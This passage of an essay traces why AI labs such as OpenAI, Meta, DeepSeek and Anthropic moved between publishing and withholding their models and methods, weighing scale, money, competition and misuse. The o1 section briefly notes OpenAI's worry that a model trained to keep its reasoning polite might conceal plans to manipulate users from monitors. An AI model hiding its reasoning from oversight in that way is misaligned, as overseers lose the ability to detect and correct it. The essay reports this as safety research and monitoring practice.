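Compute still keeps people away from the frontier, because the leaders' budgets grow as well. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan it was raising. He estimated that training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, before any research. DeepSeek has excellent engineers and more money than almost any terrorist group, so this is good evidence that expense can keep a capable organisation from matching the leaders. But Liang also put DeepSeek only 12 to 18 months behind the leaders, so the expense offers little protection if last year's best model was already dangerous.

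DeepSeek has no limit like EleutherAI's. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said the company would release even its strongest model because he saw no benefit in closing it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. EleutherAI's case for releasing a copy of GPT-3 does not support this policy, because a lab that releases its best model as soon as it is ready cannot point to years of harmless use.

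### What happened when circumstances changed

LeCun's opinions stayed much the same while he was at Meta, so they can't explain why Meta became less open. He said at VivaTech that Meta's leaders had argued every week about whether to release the weights of its language model Llama 2. He and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, were vehemently in favour. Eventually Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said Meta would release them and asked them how to do it.

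Zuckerberg later suggested that Meta might reconsider its open approach to Llama, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun now has his own documentary*. In LeCun's account, Zuckerberg set up a group called TBD Lab in 2025 to connect FAIR with the people building Llama, and FAIR got drawn into short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting publications, and LeCun decided to leave. By the time he gave this account, French Tech Journal was describing Meta as having "clammed up" and Chinese labs as leading in open models.

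This account comes from someone who had lost the argument and started another company, although he insisted he was not bitter. It suggests that competition changed Meta's policy more than any new theory of progress did. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away without undermining its main business, and this made it harder for other companies to sell access to their models. Once Meta was struggling to keep up, secrecy would have looked more attractive. Zuckerberg may also have come to believe more strongly in scale, but he could have believed in it all along and let LeCun run an open lab because it helped recruitment.

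LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Hawley, 2026, *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion*) and promised to publish papers and release code. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that things move faster in the open and that it was "in our best interest" to build a research community around the company, according to Metavert. The promise is consistent with what LeCun had said for years. But a new lab that had no product and needed to hire researchers would say the same thing, so the promise is little evidence of whether the belief would last after a commercial success.

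DeepSeek is a better test because its commercial position changed greatly. In 2024 it had no outside investors and no immediate plans to seek them, and Liang said, "We will not change to closed source." Two years later he was raising money and discussing a stock market listing, and he told the new investors the same thing. ChinaTalk reported in August 2026 that DeepSeek had released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially for free.

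Liang said that publishing its weights did DeepSeek's business no harm as long as the company kept its profits modest. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its machines in ten months. He called this a sixfold profit, which would make sense if the machines last about five years. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, another company could run the same weights, charge twenty times and take the customers. He thought no outside company could run the models profitably at DeepSeek's actual prices.

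Openness costs DeepSeek money because it limits what the company can charge. Liang told the investors that customers would use nearly as much if he doubled the price. A closed DeepSeek could presumably have doubled it and kept the extra money. Liang's willingness to forgo that money is fairly good evidence that he means what he says about openness, though he had put up 40% of the new funding himself and was in a strong position to ignore anyone who preferred higher profits.

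EleutherAI remained a nonprofit that releases models, but Leahy went on to run Conjecture. Under Conjecture's 2022 rules, even its interest in a published technique could be a secret. The two policies don't quite contradict each other, because EleutherAI was copying a model that OpenAI had already described, while Conjecture mostly wanted to hide new ways of training models faster. But in 2021 EleutherAI had called it futile to keep this technology from well-funded actors, and anyone who still believed that would have had less reason to hide a faster training method from them.

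## How OpenAI moved from publishing to withholding

EleutherAI could try to copy GPT-3 because OpenAI had published the method and withheld only the weights. OpenAI's founders had promised more openness than that when they launched it as a nonprofit in December 2015. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", in an interview that Scott Alexander quoted that month in his Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). When Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor, and that a single AI far more powerful than everything else was the greater danger. His argument was about who holds power, so it applied equally whether progress came from ideas or from compute.

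### Promises and exceptions, 2015–2016

The founders had already privately planned exceptions that the promise to Levy didn't mention. In October 2015, Altman suggested to Musk a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In a November email that OpenAI (2024) later published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

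The founders were also thinking about hiring. Their nonprofit couldn't match Google's salaries, but it could let researchers publish. While they were drafting the launch announcement, Musk wrote that its "whole point" was to attract top talent, and his draft admitted that the pay would be low compared with what others offered.

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk to object to interviews praising open AI. He said openness would not magically solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and he linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious arguments.

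Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests. Skipping them is faster, so Dr. Good can win only by having better researchers and therefore a lead. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the AI on while Dr. Good is still testing.

This argument depends on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it very quickly. Alexander agreed that openness made most sense if progress was slow and control was easy. But he suspected that researchers needed only a few basic principles, and could then reach human intelligence and beyond by simulating more neurons. This combined the insight view with the scale view, because progress would depend on ideas until somebody found the right ones, and on hardware after that.

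Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted its argument. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), a newsletter issue, reprints his reply from court documents. Sutskever reasoned that if there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open science would help "someone unscrupulous" with far more computers than anyone else to build the unsafe one. Such a person would lack only the science, which OpenAI would be giving away. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing was right in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later,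 agreeing with him.

The only reason the email gives for sharing is recruitment. It doesn't mention Altman's public argument that spreading AI widely would make the world safer. But it was a quick reply on a Saturday, so the omission may not mean much.

OpenAI's staff said in public that openness might not last. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, said soon after the launch that OpenAI shared its work by default but was not obliged to share everything. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk a draft answer for a fact-checker at Wired. The draft said that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, if a technology was dangerous. Anyone who read beyond Altman's promise could have learned that it was conditional, but would have been less likely to learn how much it had to do with hiring.

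OpenAI also did not object to secrecy at other companies. In May 2016 Google's policy staff were apparently worried that OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. Brockman told Musk he would reassure them that OpenAI had no problem with "people keeping things proprietary", and that it might earn revenue itself one day. At the time, OpenAI was mostly keeping its promise. According to The Verge's summary, its tax return for 2016 listed a handful of research papers and the test version of Gym, a free toolkit for training AI by trial and error.

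When Sutskever wrote that OpenAI need not share its science, he still thought ideas mattered more than computing power. In February 2016 he told Musk, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", and said that massive clusters of computers helped but "play a less important role". His initial comfort with secrecy therefore can't have come from a belief in scale. He worried, much as MIRI did, that a good idea would reach a bad developer who had plenty of computers.

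### The cost of compute, 2017–2018

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about clusters. He told Musk that a large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many experiments side by side, so a university could still compete with Google. Now researchers could use hundreds of chips for a single experiment and finish it in a reasonable time. He thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI was learning this from trying to build an AI that could play the video game Dota 2. The AI kept getting better as OpenAI added more computers.

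In July he wrote that if computers were too slow, "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. On this version of the scale view, compute matters because researchers need it to find the ideas.

Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to a new chip. Eighteen months earlier, he had argued that an unscrupulous person with overwhelming hardware would be a danger, but he presumably trusted OpenAI to be more scrupulous.

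OpenAI later said its founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. By 2024 the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. By the summer of 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were discussing a for-profit company. That July, Musk gave a different reason for changing direction when he forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

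In a January 2018 email to Musk, his boss at Tesla, Karpathy made the most direct argument that the importance of scale was a reason for secrecy. He suspected that compute would be necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient, because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and run it on far more computers. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete and kept publishing, he wrote, "you might in fact be making things worse", because it would be helping Google for free. He proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, which would have benefited his employer. The argument is still a good one, and it doesn't assume that anyone is malicious or careless.

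Brockman wrote to Musk on the same day. Someone had counted each institution's submissions to a leading conference, and Google was far ahead with 83 papers. Brockman defended OpenAI's record by explaining that "we don't encourage paper writing". He seems to have meant that OpenAI preferred impressive working systems, such as the Dota player, rather than that it wanted to keep its research secret. In the same email, he wanted other researchers to see OpenAI as a group that kept its rivals "honest and open via leading by example".

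In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had heard about OpenAI's new plans and wondered in an internal email whether its donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that it could "build a closed, for-profit thing on its back". Scott had to explain the email in court eight years later, as GeekWire reported, because Microsoft had by then invested billions in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

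In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would instead share more of its safety, policy and standards research. Sutskever had written much the same privately in 2016, and OpenAI deserves some credit for saying it openly before it had anything very valuable to hide. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge and expected to need substantial resources, but it did not say that this need might be another reason to publish less.

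### GPT-2's staged release, 2019

OpenAI first acted on this forecast in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, sometimes convincingly. OpenAI published a paper describing the method and released a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

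OpenAI said it withheld the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse more cheaply. It quoted its Charter, called the decision an experiment, and said it wasn't sure this was the right choice. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. They complained that they couldn't check OpenAI's results, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

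Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions while partners studied the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by three of the models.

| Month of release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not rated |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

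By this measure, doubling the size of the model in the last step added very little. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but did not think it was accurate enough to rely on alone. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had trained and released their own version, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

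It is hard to say whether the delay did any good. If hardly anybody misused GPT-2, OpenAI's caution may have worked, or the model may never have been much use to spammers, who can copy text for free. The delay let OpenAI hold back the larger versions if the smaller ones caused trouble, though it somewhat inconvenienced researchers. It could not have stopped the Brown graduates from replicating the model, since the paper gave them most of what they needed.

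OpenAI's stated reason for withholding GPT-2 is fairly believable. It had no product built on the model, and a company protecting a commercial secret would have hidden the method before the weights. The paper even reported that the largest model could still have learned more from its training data, which gave rivals a reason to build a bigger one. OpenAI did enjoy the attention, and in March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors. But if it was withholding GPT-2 to impress investors, it is odd that it released the full model that November.

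### GPT-3's method without its weights, 2020

OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper in May. The GPT-3 paper disclosed a lot by later standards, including the model's size (175 billion parameters), the sources and proportions of its training data, its main settings, and the compute used (about 3 × 10^23 operations). But this time OpenAI never released the weights. In June it began selling access to the model through an API, a service that lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get an answer back.

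OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model. The first was that the revenue would pay for research, safety and policy work. It also said that most small companies couldn't afford to run such a large model themselves, and that selling access would make it easier to respond to misuse. When it withheld GPT-2 sixteen months earlier, it had talked almost entirely about misuse.

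None of these reasons applies to the method. Customers couldn't use a paper in place of the model, so OpenAI could sell access even if everyone knew how it had made the model. Publishing also pleased the researchers and showed off the product. A lab that believed in scale might have thought the paper fairly harmless, because very few readers could spend millions of dollars repeating the work.

Those few readers included Google, the competitor OpenAI was most worried about. Karpathy had warned about this two years earlier. If OpenAI's leaders had taken his argument as seriously as they took compute, they would have hidden the scaling laws, which let a rich rival predict what it will get for its money. The GPT-3 paper helped rivals decide to build similar models. OpenAI may not have expected them to respond so vigorously, or it may have thought the credit was worth the added competition.

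In September 2020 Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". Altman texted him that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", that Microsoft was the least compromising way to get the money, and that OpenAI could still offer everyone access through the API. Musk suggested that it should at least change its name. Keeping up with DeepMind was a reason Altman gave in private, in addition to the public one of paying for research on safety.

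### An open model to discourage rivals, 2022

Two years later Altman considered the opposite policy for much the same reason. In a message to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on ordinary computers, before Stability AI, a start-up known for open image models, or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

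Altman also mentioned safety. He believed that OpenAI could make a better aligned model than its competitors would, and that a model like GPT-3 no longer presented much risk after two and a half years. EleutherAI had argued something similar in 2021, but it wanted more people to be able to work on large models, while Altman hoped that fewer would get the money to train them.

OpenAI did not release such a model at the time, but the email shows that the company's leaders could treat openness as a way to hurt competitors. Whether a lab releases or withholds weights is therefore not proof of generosity or greed.

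### GPT-4 and "we were wrong", 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT made the company famous. Anthropic released its first Claude model the same day. OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4, with exam results and examples of dangerous requests the model had learned to refuse, but withheld details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4, but said it would share further details with outside experts who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

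In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss using models trained with no more than one ten-thousandth of its compute. The report's graph showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see how accurate the prediction was without learning how much compute OpenAI had used. In 2020, OpenAI had published both its scaling formula and the numbers. Now it publicized the formula's success but withheld the numbers, which would have helped a rival plan its own training run.

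When The Verge asked Sutskever why OpenAI no longer shared its research as it used to, he answered "we were wrong". He said that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, it made no sense to open-source it, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. Of OpenAI's two official reasons, he called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a long time to build, he said, and many companies wanted to do the same thing. He thought safety would become a more salient reason as models became more capable.

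Sutskever had written in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, so "We were wrong" is a strange description of what happened. By that account, OpenAI was following its plan, not correcting a mistake. But the public had heard a simpler promise from Altman, and it was perhaps easier to call that promise an error than to explain that Sutskever had never meant it to last.

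Sutskever's ranking of competition above safety is valuable evidence because putting safety first would have made OpenAI look better. It also fits what OpenAI withheld, since knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has would help a competitor a good deal but wouldn't help a fraudster write phishing emails. Some people suspected that OpenAI was hiding its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever replied that the data was a kind of technology, kept secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters, though both explanations could be true.

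The best safety argument for withholding the method was the 2016 argument about an unscrupulous developer with a lot of hardware. In 2023 that developer could have been a hostile government or a company in too much of a hurry. Keeping such a developer from catching up requires the same secrecy as holding back competitors. OpenAI may sincerely have wanted to do both, but according to its chief scientist, it was mostly thinking about competitors.

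### Hidden reasoning and open weights, 2024–2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in a long private text before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This was a new way to turn compute into ability, and OpenAI disclosed little about it. Graphs in its announcement showed that o1 did better with more training compute and more time to think, but the compute axes had no numbers, and OpenAI did not describe the training algorithm.

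OpenAI also hid the model's private reasoning and showed users a summary written by the model. Part of the reason was safety. OpenAI hoped to monitor the raw reasoning for things like a plan to manipulate the user. Training the model to keep its reasoning polite might teach it to conceal such plans, so OpenAI wanted to avoid that training, but it also did not want users to see whatever the unrestrained model wrote. The announcement also gave user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons.

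The monitoring argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain all the secrecy. OpenAI could have avoided training the reasoning and still shown it, with a warning, to people who asked. Competition explains more, because a rival with thousands of examples of o1's reasoning could train its own model to imitate them, which is much easier than working out how to produce such reasoning from scratch. OpenAI warned some users who tried to make the model reveal its reasoning that they might lose access.

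DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its reasoning visible and its weights free to download. Shortly afterwards Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that open source wasn't the company's highest priority. In August OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that this version still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Anyone who ran the models could read their raw reasoning, although OpenAI advised developers to filter it before showing it to ordinary users.

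These models are a limited exception to the trend towards secrecy. OpenAI did not publish the training data or the full training recipe. The larger model was roughly as good at reasoning as o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI had been selling for months. Two days after releasing these models, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private. OpenAI was willing to give away a model close to what others were already giving away. This fits a sincere policy of releasing only models whose dangers are known, but it is also what Altman had proposed in 2022 for a less noble reason.

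### Musk v. OpenAI, 2024–2026

Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, arguing among other things that it had abandoned the mission he had given it money to pursue. He accused it of breaching a charitable trust, and a jury trial began in April 2026. By then he owned xAI, a direct competitor, so a victory would also have benefited him commercially.

The court might have had to decide what the founders had promised. Altman's statement to Levy sounds like a promise to share everything. Sutskever's email, which Musk had agreed with, took "Open" as a promise about who benefits from AI. OpenAI's articles of incorporation could support either side, since they say that it will seek to distribute its technology "for the public benefit when applicable". A lawyer could probably use "when applicable" to defend almost any decision to withhold something.

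Musk's claims failed in May 2026 because he had filed them too late. He had posted about the "opposite of open" more than three years before he first sued. The result did not settle whether OpenAI ever owed anyone its research, or whether it broke a promise by withholding it.

The case made many private emails public. GeekWire cautioned that one batch of exhibits was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. OpenAI published its own selection to counter those claims. Together, the two selections cover 2015 to 2018 quite well but contain much less about the years when OpenAI stopped publishing its methods.

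### How much scale, money and misuse explain

Fear of misuse explains OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 better than its later decisions, though it was part of the reason OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it. It explains much less about GPT-4, because the details OpenAI left out were mostly useful to people building large models. Sutskever had originally worried that someone reckless among them would build an unsafe AI, but OpenAI did not try very hard to keep its methods from such a person while it was publishing scaling laws. One can defend this by saying that AGI still seemed a long way off in 2020, but that doesn't explain why it seemed so much closer in March 2023, when Sutskever himself said that safety was not yet the main reason for withholding details.

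The scale view had a large effect on OpenAI's publishing, mostly because it persuaded the founders that they needed billions of dollars, and investors who provide billions want something to sell. If OpenAI had gone on believing that progress depended on a few excellent researchers, it might have remained a nonprofit that rewarded them partly by letting them publish. Karpathy argued directly from scale to secrecy in January 2018, but in 2020 OpenAI still published the two papers that were most useful to a competitor pursuing scale.

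Money and competition best explain the timing. OpenAI stopped releasing its models' weights once it could sell access to them, and it kept its method secret once ChatGPT had shown how much it was worth. It released weights again after free models from other companies had made them less valuable. Because Sutskever had argued early on for eventually closing the lab, nobody at OpenAI had to give up a principle to do any of this. He would probably have wanted to close it at some point even if it hadn't needed the money, since he had accepted the case for doing so when OpenAI was three weeks old and had nothing to sell.

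## The case that efficiency ideas are a lab's most valuable secret

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Several of them had worked out the scaling laws there and then led the training of GPT-3, so they believed in scale as firmly as anyone. OpenAI had published their formula, so any rival could use it to predict how much a model would improve with more compute. At Anthropic they kept most research of that kind secret.

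Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't think clever methods decide how far AI can go. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which listed seven things that matter, such as the amount of compute and the quality of the data. In early 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believed it and that cleverness and new techniques don't "matter very much". But Anthropic still guards its own techniques closely.

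These positions are compatible if ideas mainly lower the cost of progress, so that a lab still has to buy compute but gets more for its money. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that older neural network designs had prevented compute from being used effectively, and that he thought of inventions like the transformer as removing that obstacle.

### What a twofold gain is worth

In January 2025 Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, used some round numbers to show how this works. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so doubling the budget adds about 6:

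20 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 6

An idea with a compute multiplier of two has the same effect as doubling the budget, so it adds about 6 points for every lab. But without the idea, a rich lab would have to pay far more than a poor one to get those points.

| Training budget | Tasks solved without the idea | Tasks solved with it | Extra spending that would have the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 26% | $1 million |
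| $10 million | 40% | 46% | $10 million |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% | $100 million |

More generally, if the multiplier is m and the training budget is B, the idea replaces extra spending of

(m − 1) × B

This somewhat overstates the value to a lab that would never have spent the extra money. Amodei thinks the leading labs usually would have spent it, because better models are so valuable that companies put any savings into training smarter ones. The large lab's 6 points may also bring in more revenue, since its customers can't get a model as good elsewhere.

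Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly discovers compute multipliers. Many are small, about 1.2x, while some are about 2x and a very few are about 10x. Four of the small ones combined give slightly more than a doubling (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), if they don't interfere with one another.

In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that many of these discoveries are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Under the formula, a multiplier of 1.2 would be worth $100 million to a lab with a training budget of $500 million, but it would have saved only $2 million on a $10 million model. As budgets grow, people who believe in scale have more reason to hide ideas they might once have published.

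An idea also gives a lab a lead over its competitors, though perhaps a shorter one than one would expect. Amodei said at the same event that spending on models was growing about tenfold a year. A budget growing that fast doubles in under four months, so an idea with a multiplier of two puts a lab less than four months ahead. If budgets grew only threefold a year, which was his 2026 estimate for the whole industry's compute, the same idea would put the lab seven or eight months ahead. Such a lead hardly changes when the world gets powerful AI, but it is a long time for a lab with two or three close competitors.

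### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the company's policy on publishing research, and came out six days before Claude's public release. Anthropic defines capabilities research as work that makes AI better at tasks in general, including work that makes language models more efficient. It generally doesn't publish this research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It does publish methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, and studies of whether those methods work.

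A 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, gives a fuller argument for withholding. Even if nine in ten developers are careful, the tenth is the most likely to build something dangerous, and it can read whatever the others publish. Like Bostrom, the reviewers worried that labs in a close race would skimp on safety. They acknowledged that their argument assumes the leaders are fairly responsible, because otherwise secrecy only concentrates power in the hands of irresponsible labs.

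Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's safety research on interpretability had no commercial value for its first four years, and that the company published all of it so that others could benefit. But in 2023 he said that he and his colleagues used to attract recruits with this research until other labs noticed and took it up too. He was pleased, because this got competitors to work on safety.

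Anthropic's distinction between safety and capabilities is not always clear in practice. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published as safety research, trains a model to follow written principles, which reduces the need for human feedback. Anthropic also cited the method in *Core views* as an early example of AI speeding up AI research.

The obvious objection is that hiding efficiency ideas protects Anthropic's revenue. In notes titled *Anthropic*, the software designer Andy Matuschak found it troubling that the company's essay never discussed incentives, since founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that labs also have commercial reasons to publish, because papers attract investors and talented researchers. But Anthropic gets much of that benefit from its safety papers, and can keep secret the research that would help a competitor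 most.

Anthropic was withholding capabilities research before it had significant sales to protect, which is some evidence that revenue wasn't the original reason. According to Amodei, its revenue went from nothing to $100 million during 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. But it had investors, including Google, before those sales, and a company that expects to sell something has good reason to keep the method secret beforehand. The policy has since become much more profitable without changing much, so it is impossible to tell from the policy alone which motive now sustains it.

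### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Competitors couldn't have learned the training method by chatting with Claude, so releasing it would not have given away any compute multipliers. But a release would have demonstrated that such a chatbot was possible, which could have persuaded other companies to spend more on building their own.

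Amodei later said that Anthropic delayed for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was or whether it wanted to start a race. OpenAI started one when it released ChatGPT that November. Amodei said that Anthropic had arguably had the chance "to seize the ChatGPT moment" and that waiting had "real commercial consequences".

This is better evidence of sincerity than the publication policy, because Anthropic gave up something it could have sold. It is hard to say how much better, because the company may not have known what it was giving up. Few people in the summer of 2022 foresaw how popular a chatbot would be.

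Anthropic's stated reason for releasing Claude in 2023 was that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay *Anthropic core views on AI safety* suspected that money had something to do with it. As the commenter remembered it, Claude's first limited release came about two months after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had been Anthropic's biggest funder, went bankrupt, and about a month before Google invested. Both explanations could be true. Amodei said in 2026 that AI companies without revenue would not be able to raise money or buy the next year's compute.

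### Who knows what inside Anthropic

In August 2023, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic had begun over the previous few months to limit knowledge of each compute multiplier to the employees who needed it. He compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. More people might be able to leak one secret, but very few could leak them all. If everyone at a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, he said, he could guarantee that the company had both a leaker and a spy.

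Labs have reason to compartmentalize efficiency ideas, because the damage from leaks multiplies. Suppose Anthropic has ten ideas with a multiplier of 1.2 each, and they combine perfectly. A rival that learns one of them gets 1.2 times as much from its compute, while a rival that learns all ten gets about six times as much (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

Amodei admitted that if a state made stealing Claude 2's weights its top priority, it would succeed. Anthropic's goal was to make an attack cost more than training an equivalent model. Ideas are harder to protect in this way than weights. Stealing weights requires copying a huge file, but Amodei said that some of the secrets were "like a one line equation", which an employee could remember.

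Anthropic introduced these limits only after it had started selling Claude, and limiting access helps a company keep trade secret protection. But Anthropic was also growing, and details of competitors' models had been leaking. Amodei urged other labs to adopt the same measures, even though their leaks were "narrowly helpful to Anthropic".

Outsiders have no good way to check how valuable the hidden ideas are. Amodei took an estimate of 1.68-fold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency from a paper his team at OpenAI published in 2020. In 2025 he guessed the figure was about fourfold, but readers could not see the internal results that presumably informed his guess. Anthropic later showed some of its evidence to METR, on terms that let the company redact what the public saw.

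Wasil and colleagues proposed that labs set up review boards, with members from their safety and security teams, to consider catastrophic risks before publishing. They also wanted labs to store unpublished findings in private, time-stamped repositories. Researchers could then prove later that they had found something first, and if a lab opened its repository, outsiders could see what it had known and when. Until then, outsiders would have to trust the lab.

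### Did Anthropic push the frontier anyway?

Some critics think Anthropic's releases sped up AI more than its secrecy slowed it down. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had heard from an employee that the company wanted to be close to the leading labs but not ahead of them. The commenter thought this reasonable, but believed that Claude was better than any public model when Anthropic released it. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a longer critique, which accuses Anthropic's leaders of repeatedly giving early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

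Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is harsher. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic dropped a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

Amodei replied in 2023 that the downsides of Anthropic's approach were "not zero" but that the company had been relatively responsible. He said it had not caused the acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023, and he thought Google's reaction to ChatGPT might have mattered ten times more than anything else. Once the race had begun, he said, Anthropic did what it needed to stay on the frontier. According to *Core views*, Anthropic wanted to be there because some dangers may appear only in the most capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones, so careful researchers who stayed far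 behind would be studying the wrong systems.

This answer holds up fairly well for 2022, when Anthropic did wait, but less well for Claude 3 Opus and its successors. Safety researchers need a frontier model to study, but they don't need it to be on sale to the public. Anthropic sells its models because it needs money to train the next ones. Hiding the method makes Claude harder to copy, but competitors can still see how good Claude is, and each impressive release gives them a reason to hurry.

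### Aschenbrenner and foreign spies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worried less about rival companies than about the Chinese government. In June 2024 he argued in *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that American labs were practically handing it the key secrets for AGI. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would not help China much. Protecting algorithms was more urgent, in his view, because the labs were already developing the methods for AGI, years before there would be an AGI to steal.

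Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. A lab that kept its secrets for two years would therefore have a tenfold advantage, and after four years it would be a hundredfold. He compared this with the American controls on exporting AI chips, which he thought might triple the cost of compute for Chinese labs. A Chinese lab that paid triple for its compute but stole a threefold efficiency gain could train the same model as if neither had happened:

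(1/3) × 3 = 1

A lab that had the idea but not the cheap chips would still be behind an American lab that had both, but by a factor of three instead of nine.

He also had a reason that belongs to the insight view. He expected labs to run out of training text, after which they would need a new method because more compute alone would no longer produce better models. A country without that method would be stuck, however many chips it bought. If the United States kept the method secret, it might have a lead of one or two years, which would leave time to make the systems safe, whereas one or two months would not be enough.

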